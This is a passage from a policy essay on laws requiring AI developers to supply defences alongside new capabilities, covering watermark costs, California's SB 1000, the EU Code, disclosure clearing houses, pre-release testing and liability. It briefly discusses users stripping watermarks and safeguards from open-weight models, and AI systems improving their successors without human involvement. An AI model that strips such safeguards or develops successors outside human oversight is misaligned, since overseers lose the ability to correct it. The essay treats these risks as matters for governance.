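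Anthropic and OpenAI found December's cryptographic weaknesses with unreleased models, so a duty tied to release would not have required them to warn anyone. A law could instead impose the duty when a company's tests reveal a dangerous capability, whether or not the company plans to release the model. Regulators would then need a way to learn about models that nobody outside the company has seen, and the company would have a reason to test less thoroughly.

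## Who pays, and whether the duty protects large companies

A company that has to supply a detector pays most of the cost before anyone uses it. Its engineers must build the detector, add the mark it detects to the product and keep both working, which costs roughly the same for ten thousand customers as for a hundred million.

Suppose a detection tool costs $2 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a firm that takes in $10 million, and 0.02% for one that takes in $10 billion. If both would otherwise have a 15% profit margin, the small firm's $1.5 million profit becomes a $500,000 loss, while the large firm's $1.5 billion profit falls by about 0.13%. The small firm can't easily pass the cost on to customers, because the large firm hardly needs to raise its prices. A large company can therefore gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors proportionally more, an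 effect economists call "raising rivals' costs".

The $2 million figure is invented, and no developer seems to have published what its detector costs. *Making AI transparency work* (2026), a paper on the EU rules by the law firm Clifford Chance, lists computing, infrastructure and operating costs among the open questions about watermarks. In bill analyses reproduced by CalMatters, Senator Becker, who wrote California's law, argues that current provenance standards cost little "relative to costs of model development". That is convincing for a company that spent $50 million training a model, but less so for someone who spent a few hundred dollars adapting a downloaded one, whom the law now also covers.

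Penalties can add to the imbalance. A year of California's daily penalties would take 18% of the small firm's revenue, because the amount doesn't depend on a company's size. The EU's AI Act treats small and medium-sized companies more leniently, capping their fines at the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover. A firm with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks at most €300,000.

### Exemptions, fees and borrowed tools

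California's original threshold of one million monthly users protected small firms completely, but it also penalised growth. A company that earns $4 a year from each monthly user, before paying for a detector, would earn almost $4 million just below the threshold. Once it passed a million users, it would owe $2 million for the detector and need 1.5 million users to earn $4 million again. The exemption also left defenders with no way to check content from small generators, which fraudsters can use as easily as large ones.

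According to the Senate's analyses, SB 1000 removed the threshold so that it would cover people who download and modify open-source systems. The version the Senate passed in May removed it without offering small providers a cheaper way to comply. The Assembly then added the clause that lets a provider send users to someone else's tool.

That clause could make a great difference. Take a hundred of the small firms and one of the large ones, and suppose that a single shared tool also costs $2 million a year:

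| Arrangement | Each small firm pays | The large firm pays |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm runs its own tool | $2 million (20% of revenue) | $2 million (0.02%) |
| All firms split one tool equally | About $20,000 (0.2%) | About $20,000 (0.0002%) |
| All firms split one tool by revenue | About $1,800 (0.02%) | About $1.8 million (0.02%) |

A real shared tool would cost more, because it would have to read many companies' marks and answer more queries. Even at five times the price, an equal split would cost a small firm only 1% of its revenue. But the clause covers only the detection tool, so each provider still has to put a compatible mark in its content or build on a model that already does.

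The EU has no exemption for small providers, but its Code of Practice lets providers with fewer than a million monthly users charge heavy users of an expensive detector. If each check costs the provider one cent, a bank that screens 50,000 calls a day costs it $182,500 a year, which it could recover through the fee. It could not recover much of the cost of building the detector, because the fee has to be proportionate to operating costs.

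The other concessions in the Code are probably worth more. The Code (Bontcheva and colleagues) lets signatories use marks and detectors from a model supplier or a specialist company, although the signatory remains responsible if they fail. Signing also saves paperwork. According to the European Commission, different national authorities will individually assess any provider that complies in another way. A company with a legal department can handle those assessments much more easily than one with twelve employees.

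About half of the roughly 190 organisations that had signed the Code by the end of July were small and new companies, according to the European Commission (2026). By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part for providers, including Google, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Many small firms therefore seem to find the Code manageable, but firms that found it too expensive would not have signed. The signatories also include organisations whose main business isn't generating content, such as Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council.

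### Who asked for what in California

The published analyses of SB 1000 attribute the removal of the threshold to Becker, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit, supported it. The analyses don't show lobbying for it by large companies, which might have sought the change if they had wanted to use the law against small ones.

In the California Legislature's committee analysis of June 2026, TechNet asks for other changes: an exemption for sales to businesses, more freedom to use operational data to maintain the tools, and direct duties for licensees so that model developers don't have to police them. The first and third requests would mostly help companies that supply models to others, and the third would move work to their customers, many of which are smaller. The final law has no general exemption for business sales and still requires developers to do some policing of licensees.

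The bill had no registered opponents in June, and still had none on 25 August, when the Assembly passed it 72 to 0. But in June, GitHub, the code-sharing site owned by Microsoft, publicly joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for changes to the licensing rules. The list of registered positions includes no association of small AI developers. Small developers, such as a student with a home-made image generator, are unlikely to follow committee hearings in Sacramento, so their silence is weak evidence that they can afford the duty.

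### Google as a supplier to its rivals

Shared tools remove most of the fixed cost of countermeasures, but someone has to own the tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* reported that OpenAI was the first major rival to adopt Google's SynthID watermark. If even OpenAI prefers to use another company's watermark, a company a thousandth of its size is unlikely to develop its own.

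Google could use this position to raise the price, offer rivals an older version, or learn from them how well their marks survive. There is no evidence that it has done any of these. But the EU Code's rule on replacing detectors would make it awkward for a customer to leave. A company that switched from SynthID to another watermark would need access to a SynthID detector for as long as people wanted to check its old pictures.

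Dependence also creates a technical risk. If someone finds a reliable way to strip SynthID from images, Google's and OpenAI's watermarks could fail together. But a bank would rather connect its systems to one widely used watermark than to many obscure ones.

The risk is smaller where the technology is open. Anthropic, for example, can run its own version of Google's published text watermark. Signed metadata follows C2PA, an open standard whose steering committee includes Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI. But the Code requires images to carry an invisible watermark as well as metadata, so a small company still has to find a watermark supplier even though the metadata standard is open.

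According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a consortium open to small firms would operate the shared detector that the Code allows. The consortium would give Google's customers some say over price and access, though its largest members could still dominate it. Regulators could reduce that risk by requiring the consortium to admit any provider on published terms and to set fees according to revenue.

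### Early access and competition

Defender-first access costs the recipients little, and its effect on competition depends on who receives it. Most of Project Glasswing's named launch partners, which got the longest head start, were large companies.

This favouritism does little harm when the software is used by everyone, because customers of every size get the same updates. But if JPMorganChase finds and fixes flaws in its internal software, such as its payment system, a regional bank gains nothing, and criminals who meet stronger defences at the large bank may try the small one instead. A security company with early access could also advertise protection that its competitors cannot offer.

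Choosing large organisations first is still defensible, for the reasons Anthropic gave. Small banks usually buy their software from specialist suppliers, so giving those suppliers access would protect many banks without adding many recipients. A law that required early access could also make the developer publish its selection criteria and treat direct competitors alike, to prevent it from using security as a pretext for rewarding its best customers.

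### Open-weight models

An open-weight developer has trouble complying however much it spends, because users can delete the step that adds the watermark. Some researchers have therefore tried to train the watermark into the model's weights, so that the model produces marked text without a separate step.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested existing watermarking methods against three common changes that users make to models, and concluded that the watermarks were not durable. The changes were fine-tuning (training a model further), quantisation (storing its parameters less precisely) and merging (combining its parameters with those of another model). Most people who make these changes aren't trying to remove a watermark.

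A user who merges models can accidentally remove a watermark without knowing it was there. Suppose a watermark raises the share of favoured words from 50% to 70%, and a user averages the marked model with an unmarked one. If that halves the effect, the share falls to 60%. In a 200-word passage, the number of favoured words drops from 140 to 120, or from 5.7 standard deviations above chance to 2.8. Detecting the mark with the same confidence as before would take about 800 words. Real models don't respond so neatly.

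Researchers are trying to make watermarks survive later changes to a model. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) simulates merging while training the watermark, which it says no earlier work had done directly. *OpenStamp* (2026) tests marks against ordinary fine-tuning, quantisation and up to 60 million tokens of further training intended to erase them. It also cites earlier evidence that training a model to follow instructions can weaken the mark in its answers to instructions, which are what most users want, while leaving it strong in general text. All this work is on text, but California's duty covers only images, video and audio.

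One response is to exempt open-weight developers, or at least ask less of them. The first draft of the EU Code suggested building marks into the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, but the final version only encourages model-level marking. It also lets open-source developers advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata, instead of banning removal by contract. GitHub's coalition wanted California to copy this concession. It is narrower than the coalition's summary suggests, because it replaces only the contractual ban. The AI Act's marking duty still applies to open-source generators.

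A full exemption for open-weight models would protect hobbyists and academic laboratories, but fraudsters would know which models to use. Meta and Alibaba have also released open-weight models, so an exemption based on the licence could excuse some of the world's richest companies while a start-up with a closed model had to pay.

California instead relies on hosting sites, which may not knowingly offer non-compliant systems from January 2027, according to CalMatters. At first this ban could apply to only a few models, because the law exempted providers with fewer than a million users. SB 1000 extended the ban to almost any public image, video or audio generator, including one made by a student.

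A hosting site could run each new model, generate a few pictures and check them for the mark. But the law sets no minimum size for hosting sites, so the fixed cost of testing would again be harder for small ones to bear. GitHub can afford automated tests, while a university that hosts its researchers' models may decide to stop hosting them. The word "knowingly" in the law reduces the burden but gives sites a reason not to test.

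The remaining dispute was over licences. The June draft required developers to end the licence of anyone they knew had modified a system so that it no longer complied. GitHub objected that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, which lets people safely build on one another's work. Kühn (2026) replied for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software, in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*. He argued that permissive licences let a distributor add terms, and that the best-known stricter licence, the GPL, already ends when someone violates it. He added that none of the widely used systems is truly open source anyway.

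Kühn is right that licences can include such a term, but adding one would still leave users with less freedom than they have now. Black Forest Labs, for example, has released some image models under the permissive Apache licence, though it withholds the training data that purists would require. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video evidence, defended termination as the only way to stop a licensee from running an unmarked version indefinitely. On 17 August, it asked legislators to keep the provision as drafted. Four days later, the legislators amended the bill to let developers choose between ending the licence and sending a notice.

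### What happened after the GDPR

The best evidence on whether digital rules favour large companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites before and after that date, recording which outside suppliers they used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%.

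*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022), a study of more than 110,000 websites, measured concentration by squaring each supplier's market share and adding the results. Suppose one supplier serves 60 websites and two others serve 20 each. The index is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44. If the large supplier falls to 57 websites and the small ones to 14 each, the total drops by 15%, but the index rises to about 0.50. The large supplier gained market share even though it lost business, and the study found much the same for Google.

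Both overall changes in the first study had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. The researchers had no clean comparison group, because many websites outside Europe also changed their practices. They counted websites rather than revenue.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It estimated that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the arrival of new ones. Many of the apps that left had few users, but the fall in new arrivals is more worrying because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed. Because the GDPR applied to nearly every app at once, this study also lacked a clean comparison group.

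The GDPR regulates how a company collects, stores and shares personal data. Detection is much easier to hand to a supplier, so a detection duty should drive out fewer products than the GDPR did. The finding about suppliers is easier to apply to AI. An app maker that worries about fines may choose a model from a large developer whose marks regulators already know, even if a smaller developer's model is better or cheaper.

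### Early signs from the AI detection duties

Small companies will probably have to adjust the most, because most of the big image generators in Rijsbosch and colleagues' survey already marked their pictures. Many smaller apps can inherit a mark from a model supplier, which is cheap but makes them more dependent on that supplier.

It is too early to know whether the duties have pushed anyone out of the market. California's duty began applying to small providers on 30 September 2026, and the EU's grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. No study seems to have measured closures, new entrants or market shares since then.

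California's duty covers image generators but not text generators, so researchers could track small companies of both kinds and see whether the image companies more often close or switch to models from Google and OpenAI. The EU's rules also cover text, so the comparison would work only for companies that sell mainly in the United States.

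## Other ways to get defences in place first

A co-release duty requires the developer to supply a defence and to hold the product back until that defence is ready. Lawmakers could instead give these tasks to different people, or drop one of them. The main alternatives differ in who has to act, how soon defenders benefit, and what happens when nobody knows how to build a countermeasure.

| Approach | Who acts | How quickly | If no countermeasure exists |
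|---|---|---|---|
| Private reports to a government clearing house | Whoever discovers the capability, then the responsible agencies | Possibly before training ends | Officials get a warning, but the developer can still release the model |
| Published safety reports | The developer | Around release | The developer can release the model anyway |
| Official tests with a power to block | Government or licensed testers | Before release | Officials can keep the model off the market |
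| A wait before a model helps build its successor | The developer | Perhaps 60 to 90 days per model | The successor may arrive later, but the current model doesn't |
| Preparing while a capability spreads | Governments and exposed organisations | Months to years | General precautions still help |
| Public funding | Legislators, then researchers and engineers | Often years | The money can pay for a search |
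| Liability | Injured people and courts | After the harm, though fear of lawsuits works sooner | The developer weighs likely claims against sales |

### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

Someone who finds that an unreleased AI model can break into power stations has no single vendor to notify. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, propose a clearing house for such reports, ideally inside the US government. They wrote the proposal for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, after interviewing 66 experts. It would work like this:

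1. A finder discovers the capability. The finder could be the developer's own test team, a contractor, an independent researcher or a government laboratory.
2. The finder privately sends the evidence to the clearing house, and to the developer if the finder works elsewhere.
3. The clearing house judges how serious the report is and passes it to the agency responsible for that kind of risk.
4. The agency checks the finding and brings in whoever can reduce the danger, such as other AI companies, security firms or DNA manufacturers.
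5. These defenders prepare before the public hears about the capability.

In one of the proposal's examples, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The clearing house tells the cybersecurity agency CISA, which verifies the result. The developer tightens its security, and federal agencies use the model to find flaws that need patching. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little. Project Glasswing followed much of this process in 2026, except that Anthropic chose the defenders itself. The project's slow progress with open-source repairs suggests that the example is optimistic.

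O'Brien and colleagues think the process can work only if attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Anyone can get an open-weight model, so its safety would depend entirely on attackers not knowing what it can do. The process also needs an agreed definition of a dangerous capability, and many of the experts thought existing definitions were too vague. Under a vague definition, some companies would report everything to avoid penalties, while others would stay silent because they weren't sure the law protected them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* covers only American companies, law and agencies, so someone who found a capability in London or Beijing would need a separate arrangement.

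### What the United States has adopted

Congress has not created the clearing house. O'Brien and colleagues planned to build on a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which made companies report their largest training runs and share their safety measures. The Trump administration rescinded the order, as Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* recounts.

The remaining enforceable duties come from California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both make developers of the most advanced models disclose what those models can do, but neither requires a countermeasure or lets a regulator stop a release. SB 53 is about catastrophes, and Just Security gives its threshold as 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A voice-cloning program would fall far below that threshold, even if fraudsters used it to rob thousands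 of people one at a time.

SB 53 sets up one part of the clearing house. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. The office can therefore learn of some dangers before release, but the law doesn't require it to warn the hospitals or power companies that could prepare.

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily followed a similar sequence in December, when they told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses before telling the public. The conflicting federal statements that week are a decent reason to give one office the job of passing on such warnings.

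### Testing with a power to block

A Just Security article proposes that regulators test models before release and pause any that cross a threshold of harm set in advance. It compares this to a stress test for banks. Developers could train and refine their models freely, and regulators would step in only when a developer wanted to make one widely available. Unlike a co-release duty, this power works even when no countermeasure exists. But it requires tests that reliably identify dangerous models, and O'Brien and colleagues list the lack of such tests among the main gaps in AI governance.

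In April, Just Security wrote that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos Preview widely. Two months later, US officials did in effect stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but companies had no published standard to meet.

### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a more orderly version of this power on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that it has to slow down. The essay proposes five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

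- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each frontier model. The government could block its release, and even its training or internal use, through a defined administrative process.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with roughly the access of an employee.
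- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to help build its successor. The aim is to stop AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement. The developer could still sell the new model on the first day of the wait, so a bank worried about that model would gain no time to prepare. Defenders would benefit indirectly if later models took longer to arrive. If a company would otherwise produce a new generation every six months, a 90-day wait could stretch that to nine months at most, and to less if its staff made progress without the new model's help.

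Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of the wait. In *AI*, a newsletter post about the plan, Parekh (2026) notes that the company exempts safety and security research. Anthropic can therefore use a new model to work on defences before using it to develop the next one, which is a small-scale form of differential technology development.

The power to block models comes closest to a co-release duty. Amodei has suggested slowing the field by either limiting the computing power used for AI research or blocking new models until their developers have matching safeguards. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is more enthusiastic about the second option because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. But a developer could meet such a condition with safeguards inside its own product, without giving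 a hospital any means to defend itself. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures can catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It is waiting for better classifiers to stop misuse, which are also safeguards inside its own product.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use.

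The plan partly answers this charge because, according to Parekh, it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A firm that adapts a small model for an insurer's call centre would be exempt. The charge is stronger for a company about to reach the frontier, which would have to accept resident evaluators and face a possible government veto just as it began to compete with Anthropic.

Much therefore depends on how widely the law applies. In October, Sacks attacked an earlier bill that Anthropic had drafted. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) explains that under the draft, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counted as a frontier model. Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

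Rough arithmetic supports Sacks on this point. If a chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 10²⁵ operations take 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 7 million hours of chip time. At $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Amodei's November plan would instead judge models by what they can do, which avoids the problem but requires someone to test them.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the October draft put the company's published ideas into legislative language because policymakers wanted to see them as a bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejected this explanation and objected that Anthropic had proposed a compromise he would not accept. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and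 OpenAI to design it.

VandeHei and Allen also reply to Sacks that safety advocates have long warned about small models, especially those that users can download and strip of their safeguards. This weakens the case for exempting small models, but it also counts against Amodei's plan, which exempts them. A law can't fully satisfy both objections, because attackers can use any small model it exempts to protect competition.

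Amodei argues for a law rather than voluntary promises because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement by early December.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, doubts that anyone can hold a capability back for long. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Toner argues that only a few companies can build the first model with a new ability because it is expensive, but that the cost then falls until many people can build one. Preventing this would take increasingly intrusive control over computers and the people who use them. Toner calls the time between the first model and wide access an "adaptation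 buffer", and wants societies to use it to become more resilient.

A simple formula gives a feel for its length. If the first model costs C to train, an attacker can spend B, and the cost of matching that model falls by a factor of k each year, the attacker needs

ln(C/B) / ln(k)

years to catch up. For a $100 million model and an attacker with $1 million, this comes to 4.2 years if the cost falls threefold a year, and 2.6 years if it falls sixfold. These numbers are only illustrative. The buffer ends at once if someone publishes or steals the model's weights, and rival companies can shorten it a great deal. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

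Toner's approach is useful even when no specific countermeasure exists. A hospital can keep offline copies of its records without knowing which flaw an attacker will use, and a bank can stop accepting a familiar voice as proof of identity. These precautions also protect against attacks that use open-weight or foreign models, which a co-release requirement may not cover.

The weakness is that nobody in particular is required to act, and many of WannaCry's victims failed to use a similar buffer. A clearing house would help by telling organisations that the buffer has begun, but a legal duty to prepare would probably be more effective for the most exposed ones.

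### Paying for defences

Governments can also pay for defences directly. This suits countermeasures that protect everyone, such as repairs to free software, because no single user has enough reason to pay for them. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, gave prizes to teams whose AI systems could find and repair software flaws. In the final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. DARPA had the finalists release their systems as open source, so defenders didn't have to wait for a company to offer them access.

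The sums needed can be modest by AI industry standards. Anthropic reported flaws to 680 open-source projects. Hiring one engineer for each at $200,000 a year would cost $136 million a year, and would address the shortage of people, which early access to a model did not fix. O'Brien and colleagues also want Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute so that agencies can test models themselves or take part in companies' tests.

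Funding is slow, however, because legislators have to approve a budget before anyone can start work. It also doesn't delay a product's release, so it works best for threats that people can see coming. Governments could recover some of the money through a levy on AI companies, which would then help fund defences even when they aren't the right ones to build them.

### Liability for foreseeable misuse

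CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported in September that Sacks considered safety the developers' responsibility and said that fears about AI were "becoming a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would rather discipline the companies through product liability than through an approval system. A developer that has to pay for foreseeable misuse has a reason to supply a countermeasure, but it can choose the cheapest effective one, or withdraw the product if none exists.

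That reason is stronger the more often victims win. Suppose a detector costs $2 million a year and would prevent $10 million of fraud. If victims can identify the program in half the cases, and courts hold its developer liable in a quarter of those, the developer expects to save only $1.25 million in damages by preventing the fraud. It won't build the detector, although the public would gain a net $8 million. Liability also gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, since a company can't pay for damage far beyond what it owns.

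The EU's new strict liability rules, which cover software and apply from 9 December 2026, may also fail to cover some harms from new capabilities. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, though not that its maker was careless, and a voice cloner that works exactly as advertised may not count as defective. The rules compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, so a customer who sends their savings to a fraudster would have to sue under some other law.

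Parekh (2026) notes in a second post, also titled *AI*, that Amodei wants liability and regulation to work together, so that complying with the new rules would not protect a company from lawsuits. This seems sensible for countermeasures, because a court can judge afterwards whether a detector that met the legal minimum was good enough.

### If no countermeasure can be built

A strict duty to release countermeasures together with new capabilities becomes a ban on any capability for which nobody can build a countermeasure. Lawmakers can avoid this by making the duty depend on technical feasibility, as California did with its marking duty, but whether they should is disputed.

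Those who accept a ban think the duty would mean little without one. If a product makes severe harm possible and nobody can prevent, detect or repair that harm, people may be better off without the product until somebody can. An exemption would also discourage developers from looking for defences, because a developer that found one would have to pay for it, while a developer that found nothing could start selling. The case for a ban is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them if a defence turns out to be impossible. One step that O'Brien and colleagues list for AI companies is pausing development or deployment until proper countermeasures exist.

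Opponents reply that a product without a countermeasure may still do more good than harm. The telephone made fraud easier, and nobody had a remedy ready when it went on sale. Voice cloning helps people who are losing their speech, and they would lose access to it if it were banned because detectors are unreliable. If a developer abroad publishes an equivalent model, a domestic ban removes the benefits without stopping the misuse. Legislators who think a capability is too dangerous to sell can vote to prohibit it, which is more honest than making its release depend on whether engineers happen to find a defence.

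A middle position is to delay release or restrict access when there is no countermeasure. The developer could wait as long as a comparable defence would have taken, such as the ten months the DNA screening update took. The delay is useful only if exposed organisations spend it preparing, because otherwise it just postpones the same harm.

Restricted access lets some people benefit in the meantime. Suppose that an open release would cause 100 units of harm a month, and that limiting the product to vetted users would preserve half of the benefit but only a tenth of the harm. The net benefit per month is then:

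| Monthly benefit of open release | Ban | Restricted access | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −5 | −90 |
| 60 | 0 | 20 | −40 |
| 300 | 0 | 140 | 200 |

With these invented numbers, restricted access is the best choice when the benefit is between 20 and 180. But this result depends heavily on good vetting. If half the harm gets through instead of a tenth, restricted access is never better than both of the other options.

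The middle position therefore suits models that stay on the developer's servers, as Mythos Preview did. Developers can't restrict access to an open-weight model, so the remaining options are a delay, a ban or open release. A ban is easiest to defend when no equivalent model is already public and misuse could cause a catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 describes.

A ban would be disproportionate for ordinary image and voice generators. A law could instead require developers to provide the best existing defence, and have an independent laboratory check any claim that nothing better is possible. The EU requires a similar check when a developer says that no test can identify a gene-edited plant.
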